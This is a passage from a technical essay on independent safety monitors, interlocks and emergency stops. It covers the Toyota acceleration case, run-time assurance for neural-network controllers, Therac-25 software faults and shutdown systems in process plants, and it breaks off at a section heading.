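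The investigators themselves were more guarded, writing in a passage quoted by the lawyer Emison (2011) that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove such complex electronics and software free of errors, and that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to work out how the two agencies reached their conclusions.

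Michael Barr, an embedded software specialist, later studied the source code as an expert witness for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a fatal crash of a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma. Barr testified in October 2013 that one task on the main processor calculated the throttle position and ran many of the safety checks. If corrupted memory stopped that task, the throttle could stay open and those checks would stop too. The watchdog would not detect the failure because a timer interrupt kept resetting it. The car also had a second chip to monitor the main processor, but Barr said it would not reliably detect that the task had stopped. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before it decided on punitive damages.

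Barr considered a software fault the likely cause of the crash, but nobody has proved it. A corrupted bit of memory leaves no trace once the car is switched off, and a jury's verdict doesn't settle an engineering question. NASA's finding is compatible with the core of Barr's testimony, since NASA found no sign that an electronic fault had caused the accelerations, and Barr described a fault that the design allowed. His testimony matters for independence because, if he was right, a single failure could disable many of the Camry's safeguards.

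After NASA's report, NHTSA considered requiring brake override systems, which reduce engine power when the driver presses both pedals. An override helps when a floor mat traps the accelerator, but it helps against a software fault only if the fault can't also stop the override from working.

### The safety bag

Part 7 of IEC 61508, a catalogue of techniques, describes a monitor that it called a "safety bag" in the first edition and a "diverse monitor" in the second. In its original form, the monitor is an external computer built to a different specification from the main one. It checks only whether the main computer's actions are safe, not whether they are correct. If a railway signalling computer held a train at a red light for no reason, a safety bag would not intervene, because the mistake is not dangerous.

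The different specification is important because two teams that program the same requirements will both reproduce any error in them, whereas a list of forbidden actions is a separate document with a different purpose. In Elektra, for example, an Austrian railway signalling system from the 1980s, one channel works out how to set signals and points, and a second, programmed in another style, checks each command against the railway's safety rules. The second edition of the standard also allows a monitor on the same computer if it is independent of the function it monitors. This is cheaper, but the designer has to show that the main program can't interfere with the monitor.

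### A monitor made of logic gates

Designers can protect the monitor from the main program by building it from circuits that the processor cannot change. *Trustworthy Embedded Computing for Cyber-Physical Control* (Lerner, 2015) describes one such design, TAIGA, which is meant to protect machinery from malicious software. TAIGA is built on a field-programmable gate array and is the only path between a controller's processor and its sensors, motors and network. Rewriting its logic requires physical access to the board. Authorised staff can adjust some limits remotely, but only within fixed ranges.

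Lerner and colleagues tested TAIGA on a small tracked robot that carried cargo between two stations. The monitor followed each stage of the job and allowed only commands suited to that stage. For example, commands to one of the servo motors had to be between 500 and 750 while the robot held cargo, and between 1,200 and 2,500 after a drop. The team injected malicious commands while the robot was working, and TAIGA blocked all of them. It also had a backup controller that could return the cargo to its original station if the main controller failed.

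The monitoring circuit could meet Anderson's third condition, that a safeguard be small enough to analyse completely. It used 247 of the chip's 17,600 look-up tables, the small blocks that make up its logic. Automated proof tools confirmed that the code for a limit check accepted every permitted command and rejected all others. The monitor took at most seven clock cycles, or about 47 nanoseconds, to check a command. Passing commands between two chips took longer, but even at the slower link speed the worst delay was 1.4 microseconds, too short to matter to a robot.

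A second test shows that such proofs do not establish whether the rule itself is adequate. TAIGA guarded a simulated motor by running a copy of the controller 200 milliseconds into the future. When someone raised the motor's target speed from 1.0 to 2.5, above the limit of 2.0, TAIGA predicted the violation and handed control to the backup before it happened. The team then raised the limit to 2.75 and let the main controller resume. The motor overshot and briefly exceeded 2.75, but TAIGA did nothing, as specified, because its rule covered the average speed over 400 milliseconds. On a machine that a brief peak could break, the same rule would be a systematic fault, and putting it in hardware would not help. TAIGA's logic began as C code, which software tools converted into a circuit, so under the NRC's classification it would probably count as software.

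### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers call a Simplex-like arrangement run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017. The first edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition's title covers aircraft systems in general. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the two editions as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance and calls the method the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers such as neural networks.

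Auto GCAS, which is already in service, takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. It acts only after a human pilot would normally have pulled up, so that it doesn't interfere with deliberate low flying. That leaves less margin, but pilots might switch off a system that often took over unnecessarily. Auto GCAS contains no neural network, and the untrusted controller it guards against is the pilot, so its success is weaker evidence for monitors that have to judge the output of an AI system.

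Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, see compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation, but they doubt that it transfers easily to AI. Aircraft software has assurance levels from A, the strictest, to E. Under current practice, a level A monitor and backup can allow the complex function they guard to drop to level C. Fenn and colleagues list three conditions for this:

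- developers must still bring the AI function up to at least level C;
- the monitor must correctly detect every failure of the AI function in all operating conditions;
- no failure of the AI function may cause the monitor to fail.

They think separation can meet the third condition, but find it unclear whether anyone can meet the first two. No widely accepted method exists for measuring a neural network's failure rate, and the failures that matter most may be surprises that nobody has specified. Many monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs are themselves built with machine learning, so they raise the same problem.

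Developers must also decide what inputs the monitor receives. Suppose a neural network identifies a runway from camera images that ordinary software has first cropped and adjusted. Giving the monitor the adjusted images would be convenient, but an error in the adjustment could then mislead both the network and the monitor, so developers would have to hold that software to the monitor's stricter standard. Fenn and colleagues also consider giving the monitor its own sensor, for example to detect light too poor for the network. They cite an objection from Jha and colleagues, who argue that a monitor should use the same inputs as the main system because the main system's perception will surely be better than the monitor's. Sharing inputs gives the monitor better information, but an error in them can mislead both systems.

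### A neural network and its monitor on one chip

Separate computers add weight, cost and power consumption, which can make them impractical for small robots. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), from the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, describes a system that puts a neural network and its monitor on one chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software that runs directly on the hardware, divides the chip's cores, memory and connections between two operating systems. The untrusted system runs the network, while the trusted one runs the monitor and the simple controller and is the only one that can command the motors.

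| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted side | Linux on three cores | Linux on two cores, with Internet access |
| Trusted side | A small real-time operating system on one core | A stripped-down Linux on two cores, without Internet access |
| Main check | Is the pendulum still recoverable? | How close are the nearest obstacles? |
| Fallback | A simple balancing controller | Lower speed limits, then a stop |
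| Control cycle | 4 ms | 100 ms |

The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright by swinging the arm it is attached to. The monitor combines the pendulum's two angles and two speeds into a single number, xᵀPx, where x lists the four values and P is a fixed matrix that the team calculated in advance. The number is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of a cautious estimate of the recoverable set. At 1 the simple controller takes over, and the network gets control back only when the number falls below 0.1. Without that gap, control might switch rapidly back and forth between the two. When the team pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control.

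Strictly, the monitor should predict the pendulum's next state, because a single bad command could move it out of the recoverable set. Nesti and colleagues left this step out to save time. They argued that their estimate of the set was conservative, and the problem never arose in their tests. They also sampled states at the edge of the estimate in simulation, varying the pendulum's properties by 5%, and the simple controller recovered from all of them. They acknowledge that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

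Calculating the number took less than half a microsecond, but sending data to the network and getting a command back took up to 3.98 ms of the 4 ms cycle. The monitor therefore also checks that the network's commands are fresh. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that a missed deadline may have very different consequences in a steady state than in the middle of a sharp correction.

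The rover drove along a corridor about 20 m long, measuring distances with a laser scanner. As it approached an obstacle, the trusted side limited it to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The team ran it towards a wall at near its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within one 100 ms cycle. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands, up to a maximum of 2 m/s. The rover weaved more than usual, but the trusted side limited its speed near the walls, and it finished the course.

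The result is less reassuring at the sides of the corridor than in front of the rover. The team kept the side zones small because the corridor was only about 2 m wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They justified this partly by noting that the network could not normally command more than 1 m/s, but the attack removed that limit. The rover came through safely, but one successful run is weak evidence of how much margin was left.

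The two sides still share a chip, its power supply and the hypervisor, and a failure in any of these could disable the network, the monitor and the backup together. They also share sensor data. The laser scanner's readings go to the trusted side, which passes them on to the network, so a scanner that misses an obstacle gives both the same wrong data. Nesti and colleagues recommend adding a check for sensor faults. The experiments are good evidence that a monitor can contain a misbehaving network, but neither set of tests included a failure of the chip or the hypervisor, so they don't show that one chip can replace two if it fails. Three of the researchers also have financial ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

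### What no monitor can enforce

A monitor that can only watch a program and stop it cannot enforce every rule. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only rules whose violation happens at a definite point and cannot be undone. It can enforce "The drone never crosses the boundary" but not "The drone eventually delivers the parcel," because the drone could always still deliver the parcel later. Adding a deadline makes the failure detectable, but stopping the drone when time runs out doesn't deliver the parcel. A Simplex system can do more than Schneider's monitor because it can substitute its own commands, but to enforce the delivery rule it needs a backup that can make the delivery.

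With physical equipment, a monitor also can't help if measurements reveal the danger too late, as in the sepsis example. If the drone's sensors can detect obstacles only within 10 m, no monitor can make 10 m/s safe, so the speed limit has to be lowered to about 9 m/s before any obstacle appears.

The monitor also needs a safe state in which to put the system. The tank cools once its heater is off, and the rover can stand still in a corridor. An airliner can't safely shut down or stop in flight, so the 777's fallback has to be a second set of control laws that can fly the aircraft.

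## Interlocks, emergency stops and the removal of power

Most factory machines become safe once their motors stop, unlike an airliner, which has to keep flying. Engineers can therefore protect people with a circuit that cuts a machine's power whatever its controller commands. An interlock triggers this circuit automatically when a physical condition fails, for example when someone opens a guard door. An emergency stop relies on a person to press a button.

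Standards once required relays and wiring for the most abrupt kind of emergency stop, which is one reason many engineers associate safety with hardware. Since the early 2000s, the main standards have also allowed certified programmable controllers. The best-known argument for the older approach comes from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose maker replaced many hardware interlocks with software.

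### From the button to the motor

Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* describes a common circuit for a machine with one motor. The circuit has an emergency stop button, a reset button, two contactors and a monitoring device, usually called a safety relay.

1. Someone hits the button, a red mushroom-shaped head on a yellow background, and it latches down. Rigid parts inside push two contacts open, so the button does not depend on a spring to separate them.
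2. Each contact belongs to its own loop of wire, or channel. The current in each channel holds in one of two small relays inside the safety relay. When the current stops, both drop out.
3. The small relays cut the current to the coils of the two contactors. The contactors sit one after the other in the motor's supply, so the motor loses power if either of them opens.
4. Someone releases the button. This does not restart the machine, because a person must also press the reset button. Before the safety relay accepts the reset, it checks that both contactors really opened.

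The check in the last step relies on force-guided contacts. A relay's coil usually moves several contacts at once, and in an ordinary relay one can weld shut while the others move freely. In a force-guided relay, a rigid link joins the contacts, so if a power contact welds shut, the contacts that normally close when the coil is off can't close. Contactors for safety circuits have a similar arrangement. The safety relay passes a small current through one of these normally closed contacts on each contactor. If either contactor is stuck, the current can't flow and the reset button does nothing.

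| Fault | What happens when someone presses the button | Does the circuit reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| A wire in one channel breaks | The motor has already stopped | Yes, the machine won't restart |
| One of the button's contacts fails to open | The other channel stops the motor | Yes, the safety relay blocks the restart because only one channel opened |
| One contactor welds shut | The other contactor stops the motor | Yes, at the next restart |
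| Both contactors weld shut | The motor keeps running | Only by failing |

The circuit contains no program, and the machine's controller can't bypass it because the contactors are wired between the supply and the motor. It still has the weaknesses of any duplicated system. The two contactors are often the same model in the same cabinet, and a short circuit in the motor could weld both at once. The feedback check happens only at a restart. If a contactor welds in February and the machine runs without stopping until June, the fault goes unnoticed for four months, during which only the other contactor can cut the power.

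### Stop categories

Some machines stop faster if their power is not cut immediately. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, as does NFPA 79, the American standard from the National Fire Protection Association.

| Category | What happens | May an emergency stop use it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once and the machine coasts to rest | Yes |
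| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | No |

Suppose a heavy drum turns 20 times a second, or about 126 radians per second, and its moment of inertia, which measures its resistance to changes in speed, is 2 kg·m². Its stopping time is the inertia times the speed, divided by the torque that opposes the motion. If friction supplies only 2 N·m, a category 0 stop takes 126 seconds. If the motor brakes the drum in a category 1 stop and raises the total torque to 50 N·m, the drum stops in 5 seconds, so category 1 is needed where someone's sleeve could get caught in the drum.

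But a category 1 stop depends on the motor's drive, the electronics that control its speed, for those 5 seconds. Designers limit this dependence with a timer that removes the power after, say, 6 seconds, whatever the drive is doing. If the drive fails to brake, the drum will still coast for nearly two minutes after that. A faulty drive could even speed the drum up before the timer runs out. Some drives therefore also monitor the deceleration and cut the power early if the drum isn't slowing as it should.

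A Category 0 stop can itself cause damage. *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (Automation World, 2006) explains that parts of a machine with different inertia coast for different times, so a sudden loss of power can put the mechanism out of sync. A Category 2 stop is unsuitable for an emergency. J.B. Titus of Siemens, who sat on the NFPA 79 committee, gives the example of a stamping press that responds to a controlled-stop button by finishing its cycle and then waiting, which would not protect someone whose hand was under the press.

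### Safe torque off

Many modern machines stop their motors with safe torque off, a function of the electronic drive, instead of opening a contactor. The drive turns the motor by switching transistors in a precise sequence, which creates a rotating magnetic field. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, usually through two separate channels, so the drive still has power but can't produce the sequence. A transistor that fails while the signals are blocked might make the motor twitch through part of a turn, but it can't keep the motor turning.

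Dan Zachacki of Mitsubishi Electric says in Control Design that safe torque off makes the contactors unnecessary and lets the machine restart faster, because the drive never shuts down. He calls it a software-based solution, though in a typical drive a dedicated circuit blocks the signals. Safe torque off counts as a category 0 stop, and the revised IEC 60204-1 (IEC, 2016) includes requirements for it.

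The motor's cables may still carry a dangerous voltage after such a stop, so an electrician has to switch off the supply before touching them. According to the European Commission, the main isolating switch, which disconnects the supply, can also provide the emergency stop on some machines if it meets the relevant requirements. Its handle must then be red, and any background behind it must be yellow.

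### Why the emergency stop comes last

ISO 13850 is the international standard on emergency stops. Its British edition, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function triggered by a single human action and intended to avert a hazard or reduce an existing one. The main limitation is that somebody has to notice the danger, reach the button and press it, and then the machine needs time to stop. A bystander might take a second to react, but the robot arm described earlier could hit a person 50 ms after its last correction.

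For this reason standards call the emergency stop a complementary measure. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of ISO 13849-1 on safety-related control systems, says designers should first make the machine inherently safer, then add safeguards and complementary measures, and finally tell users about the remaining risks. Unless a worker bypasses it, a guard with an interlock keeps people away from a blade, or stops the blade when they open the guard, without anyone having to recognise an emergency. The emergency stop is for whatever the designer didn't foresee. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, describes it as a backup that must still be robust and within reach wherever someone might need it.

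ISO 13850 exempts hand-held machines and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. An emergency stop overrides every other function of a machine, but it is not the machine's main protection.

### When emergency stops had to be hardwired

The American rule is the easiest to date. The 1997 edition of NFPA 79 required every category 0 emergency stop to consist of hardwired electromechanical components, according to Control Design's *There's safety in machines* (2007). Software could handle only controlled stops, in categories 1 and 2. The 2002 edition kept the rule but added an exception for electronic logic, including software and communication networks. Christopher (2006), in *Machine Safety Update*, reprints the clauses. A programmable controller qualifies if an approved body has listed it for the purpose and if it meets these conditions:

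- any single failure shuts the system down in a safe state;
- the machine can't run again until someone has corrected the failure, and can't start unexpectedly afterwards;
- the protection is equivalent to that of a hardwired system;
- the design follows an approved standard for such controllers.

An annex referred designers to IEC 61508 for the last condition. The 2002 edition also required electromechanical components to perform the final disconnection of power, so a computer could command a stop but a contactor still had to cut the power. Later editions relaxed this requirement too, and allowed suitably designed drives to perform the final disconnection.

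The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1 contained a similar hardwiring rule, although Europe had pioneered the new controllers during the 1990s. The 2005 edition dropped the rule. The European version of that edition, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2006), cites IEC 62061 among the documents needed to apply it. IEC 62061, *Safety of machinery* (2005), covers programmable electronic systems that carry out safety functions on machines. European countries had until June 2009 to withdraw national standards that conflicted with the new edition.

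The 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1 rated safety functions by performance level, from a to e, according to the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. It applied to both hardware and software. Britain voted against adopting it as a European standard. In the foreword to the British edition, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2007), the national committee explained that it feared designers might use the document to build complex programmable systems that were not safe enough for their purpose. The committee recommended the standard mainly for simple systems and IEC 62061 for complex ones. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has a new clause on software and states that the safety-related parts may consist of hardware, or of hardware and software together, and may be separate from the machine's control system or part of it.

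Certified safety controllers have been acceptable in American emergency stops since 2002 and under the international rules since about 2005. Omron's *FAQ02456 of Emergency Stop Switches FAQ* says that IEC 60204-1 does not allow a safety circuit made with a programmable controller alone, but this refers to ordinary factory controllers. An ordinary controller typically has one processor. If an output transistor fails in the "on" position, the motor keeps running, and the controller may not detect the failure. A safety controller duplicates its processing, compares the results, tests its own outputs and restricts who may edit the program. For higher-risk machines, Omron recommends on the same page a product that customers can connect to safety controllers.

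Christopher describes how a safety controller can detect a stuck output. The controller feeds each output back to an input. If it has switched an output off but still detects a voltage there, it opens an extra relay that removes power from the whole output module. The relay protects against a failed transistor but not against a mistake in the safety program, because that program also controls the relay.

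Engineers had practical reasons for wanting the change. Pat Mosher, a controls engineer at General Motors, told Christopher that when someone broke the beam of a light curtain on a hardwired assembly machine, the whole system halted, and staff might then have to scrap parts and put the machine back in sequence. A programmable system could switch off just the devices that endangered the person. Control Design describes how hard it is to find the cause of a shutdown on a large machine with 20 emergency stops wired in series. Much of this praise comes from people who sell or install programmable systems, but DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, reported in *Safety-related application software for machinery* (2024) that machine builders increasingly carry out safety functions by programming safety controllers.

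The button itself remains hardware. A touchscreen button doesn't qualify, because an emergency stop device must latch and force its contacts open. Zachary Stank of Phoenix Contact, one of the engineers Control Design consulted, could imagine a software button on a certified safety display but knew of no product that allowed it. A modern emergency stop may therefore run from a physical button, through a program, to a contactor or a drive's blocking circuit.

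### The rules for machines from 2027 and for robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Like the directive, it requires machines to have emergency stops, with exceptions similar to those in ISO 13850, and requires that the stops back up other safeguards rather than replace them. The emergency stop must work at all times and in every operating mode, but the regulation does not require it to be hardwired.

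The new requirements mostly concern software. A program that performs a safety function counts as a safety component even when sold separately. Manufacturers must protect safety-related software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks. The machine must keep evidence of changes to its safety software. If a safety function relies on machine learning and can change its own behaviour, an outside body must assess it, rather than the manufacturer alone.

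The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, also sets a required level of performance and lets designers choose between relays and certified electronics. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. A robot needs an emergency stop, which a person operates, and a protective stop, which safeguards such as a gate switch or light curtain can trigger. The new edition states how reliable safety functions must be, which the 2011 edition often left implicit. It also distinguishes less capable robots from more powerful ones, includes the requirements for robots that share a space with people, and covers cybersecurity where an intrusion could affect safety.

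### The Therac-25

Standards now judge a software safeguard by its performance. The Therac-25 became famous because its maker trusted software without judging it this way. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner reconstructed the case from lawsuits, correspondence and the records of American and Canadian regulators.

For shallow tumours, the machine used magnets to spread an electron beam over the treatment area. For deeper ones, the beam hit a metal target and produced X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much of the X-rays that this treatment needed a beam current about 100 times higher than electron treatment did. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the machine used the X-ray current without the target and filter in place, the patient received a massive overdose.

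Before the Therac-25, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French partner built the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Both were older designs with a computer added for convenience, and their hardware could work safely without it. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards. Its computer both positioned the turntable and checked its position.

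One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing parts of the older machines' code. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis. It estimated, without giving a reason, that the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy was one in a hundred billion.

AECL installed eleven machines, which overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment is around 200 rads (an older unit of radiation dose).

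| Date | Place | Estimated dose | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 rads | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads | Died of cancer, but would have needed a new hip because of the overdose |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, lower than in the later Yakima case | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
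| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads | Died of complications five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 rads, in AECL's later test | Died three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads | Died of complications in April, while already terminally ill |

### The fault at Tyler, step by step

The same race condition caused both Tyler accidents. This is an error in which the result depends on which of several simultaneous tasks finishes first.

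1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, as most treatments required, filled in the other fields and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard program marked the data as complete.
2. A set-up routine read the entry, loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. This took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the command line before the eight seconds had passed.
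4. The set-up routine should have noticed the change. It set several magnets in turn and called a short delay routine for each. The delay routine looked for edits only while a certain flag was on, but it turned the flag off at the end of its first run. Later edits went unnoticed.
5. A separate routine did read the corrected entry, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The set-up routine finished, found the data marked as complete and went on to the next phase. The beam settings were now for X-rays and the turntable was set for electrons. No part of the program appears to have compared the two.

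The screen showed the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready". When the operator turned the beam on in March 1986, the machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54". The radiation had overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose, so the screen showed only 6 of 202 units delivered. Because this looked like an underdose and the machine had only paused, the operator pressed "P" to proceed, as usual. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear the patient, who had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit.

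AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could trigger it at will. It depended on how quickly the operator edited the prescription. An AECL engineer still could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

The last accident at Yakima came from a different fault, a real overflow like the one in the tank. A program added one to a single-byte variable each time it ran through its set-up checks, and the computer checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. On every 256th pass the variable rolled over to zero and the computer skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" when the variable was at zero, so the full beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for aligning the patient by means of a light.

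### The same fault on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a joint radiotherapy centre at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 had the same fault. The centre used its Therac-20 for teaching. Whenever a new class began, the machine's fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. Borger found that new students edited prescriptions in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. The same software error that had killed patients in Tyler was responsible, but it was only a nuisance in Chicago because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

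This comparison is unusually good evidence for an independent hardware safeguard because the machines contained the same error, though they differed in other ways. The interlocks only had to prevent the beam from turning on in a dangerous state, which required no information about the error or the software.

### The safeguards that AECL added

After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a turntable position switch, although it could not reproduce a failure. It improved the switch arrangement and claimed that safety had increased by at least five orders of magnitude. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November 1985. AECL did not install it then. Three more people received overdoses after the clinic's lawyer repeated the request in January 1986.

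In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective and told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment. The final list of corrections, in July 1987, included several that did not rely on the existing software:

- a circuit that shuts the beam off after a single pulse of excessive radiation, where the old system had waited for three high readings over 300 ms;
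- a potentiometer, a simple electrical position sensor, that shows operators exactly where the turntable is;
- interlocks that block the beam if the turntable is between positions or in the alignment position, and that require the target and filter to be in place for X-rays;
- a foot switch that someone must hold down while certain parts of the machine move.

A further safety review led AECL to add independent interlocks for beam spreading and energy selection. The reviewers had found no errors in that part of the code, but it was too complex for them to be confident in it. Ed Miller of the FDA could not say with certainty that AECL had found every software error anywhere in the machine, but he was confident that the new hardware and software safeguards would prevent another catastrophe.

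### How far the lesson goes

People usually take the Therac-25 to show that engineers should not replace hardware interlocks with software. Leveson and Turner agree that designers should not remove standard interlocks when they add computer control, but they still see a role for software in safety and note that programmers can build protection against software errors into the software itself.

The Therac-20's interlocks protected patients but also hid the fault. The fuses had been blowing in Chicago ever since the centre acquired the machine, and nobody traced the cause until people had died elsewhere. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25, and its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know this. The older machine's good record depended on the code and the circuits together, so it did not show that the code would be safe without the circuits. An interlock that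 trips has prevented an accident, but it has also revealed a fault, which remains if someone merely replaces the fuse. Leveson and Turner recommend that makers of hazardous equipment log and investigate every hint of danger.

Hardware would not have corrected AECL's other failings either. The company told hospitals that overdoses were impossible and that it knew of no other cases, when it had reason to know better. Error messages were cryptic and so frequent that operators learned to ignore them; one clinic reported about 40 interruptions on some days. When the Vancouver clinic described an interlock it had added to its machine, AECL called the device redundant. Leveson and Turner list poor management, overconfidence in software, weak software engineering and unrealistic risk estimates among the contributing factors. They consider it nearly as useless to blame an accident on "software error"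 as on "human error".

Nobody has established the causes of the Marietta, Hamilton and first Yakima overdoses, so it is uncertain which safeguard would have stopped them. The most likely candidate is a circuit that reacts to excessive radiation, because its response doesn't depend on the cause. It would also have to be installed in time. According to an AECL quality assurance manager, the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the last overdose at Yakima, but AECL had not installed them when it happened nine months later.

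## Separate shutdown systems in process plants

Oil refineries and chemical plants usually have two control systems. One runs the plant, and the other, called a safety instrumented system, shuts equipment down if a measurement passes a limit. Like the Therac-20's interlocks, the safety system works whatever mistake the main computer has made. In most modern plants it is a second computer with its own sensors and valves, rather than a set of relays.

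### Two control systems on one tank

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank with both systems. Suppose the tank holds petrol.

1. The ordinary control system reads the level and adjusts a control valve on the inlet pipe. One day the valve opens when it shouldn't, and the level climbs.
2. A second level sensor, connected only to the safety system, reaches the trip level.
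3. The safety system's logic solver, the part that decides what to do, cuts the current to a separate shutdown valve.
4. A spring closes the shutdown valve, and the petrol stops flowing in. The valve stays closed until someone resets it.

The shutdown system keeps the tank from overfilling even if the ordinary control system is still commanding its own valve to open. This override works only if the shutdown system's sensor, logic solver and valve all work.

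One logic solver usually serves many such chains, and the chains often share valves. On a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes, the safety system may trip on high gas pressure, low gas pressure or too little air, and in each case it closes the same fuel valves.

The logic solver is usually a certified safety controller of the kind that factories use for emergency stops. Ordinary control systems often have a spare controller, which vendors may call redundancy. Ed Marszal, who sits on the committee responsible for the process industry's safety standard, rejects that description in a podcast from Kenexis, the consultancy he runs. The spare takes over only if something detects that the first controller has failed, whereas a safety controller's processors all work at once.

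### How separate the two systems must be

IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, requires the safety instrumented system (SIS) to be separate from the ordinary control system and independent of it, but only "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". Marszal goes through the clause in another Kenexis episode and finds many exceptions. The two systems may exchange data, and they may share a sensor or a valve if the designer can show that a failure of the ordinary system won't disable the protection. A later clause requires a numerical analysis to support such sharing.

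A plant may also build its ordinary control system to the safety standard and use one system for both control and safety. Marszal sees virtually no reason to do this, because staff would then need formal approval every time they changed a set point. One of the main reasons for having two systems is to let staff keep changing the ordinary one.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes four degrees of separation between the controllers:

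- An air-gapped safety system has its own controllers, networks and programming computers, often from a different supplier, and no data link to the ordinary system.
- An interfaced system adds a simple data link.
- An integrated system keeps separate controllers but puts them on a shared network, sometimes with a shared programming computer.
- A common system runs control and safety functions in the same controller.

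In 2017, the association regarded air gaps as a legacy concept. Integrated designs were spreading, but there were still few common designs. All four types of design could be independently certified to IEC 61508, so a buyer can't tell from a certificate how separate the control and shutdown systems are.

Reducing the separation between control and shutdown systems also brings some less obvious risks. Two suppliers are likely to have different design teams, which gives some unplanned protection against shared mistakes. A single supplier has to build in that diversity deliberately. One team may also program and maintain both systems, so the association recommends separate staff, documents and test procedures. It also notes that security risks grow with integration.

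Even a limited data link between the ordinary control system and the safety system can weaken protection. Operators often use the ordinary system's screens to send resets and bypasses to the safety system. A reset lets equipment restart after a trip, and a bypass suspends a safety function so that someone can test or repair a part. A bypass set by mistake disables the protection, just as a broken sensor does.

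### A stop button that avoids the computer

IEC 61511 comes close to requiring a hardware override. Clause 11.2.8 calls for a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that operates the shutdown valves and switches independently of the logic solver. But this applies "unless otherwise directed" by the plant's safety specification, so designers can opt out in that document, and the standard doesn't require them to give a reason.

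On Kenexis, Marszal traces the clause to a story he heard in the 1990s from the late Vic Maggioli, a DuPont engineer who chaired the American committee. In the 1980s a toilet overflowed on the floor above the plant's control cabinets. Water dripped onto an early programmable controller and turned on all its outputs, so the safety system held every shutdown valve in the dangerous position. The engineers had to pull out wires until the valves lost power. Marszal warns that the story has probably been exaggerated in the retelling.

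The thorough solution is a switch in the wire between the logic solver and each valve. It works even if the logic solver has failed with its outputs on, but it is expensive, especially where the control room is a mile from the equipment. A single switch in the control cabinet that cuts the power to every output is much cheaper, but it stops the whole plant, and someone has to run to the cabinet to use it. Neither is fast enough for some hazards, such as an overspeeding turbine, which can destroy itself in under a second.

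According to Marszal, most plants now send the stop command through the logic solver, and the next edition of IEC 61511 will drop the wording on keeping the command independent of the solver. The series that IEC (2026) sold in February still contained the 2016 edition. Marszal argues that modern safety controllers detect stuck outputs and cut their power, so stuck outputs now prevent a shutdown too rarely to justify separate wiring. This argument addresses the flooded cabinet well, but it is weaker against tampering or an error in the safety program. Some equipment standards, such as American ones for boilers, may still require a hardwired switch.

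### How often the protection fails

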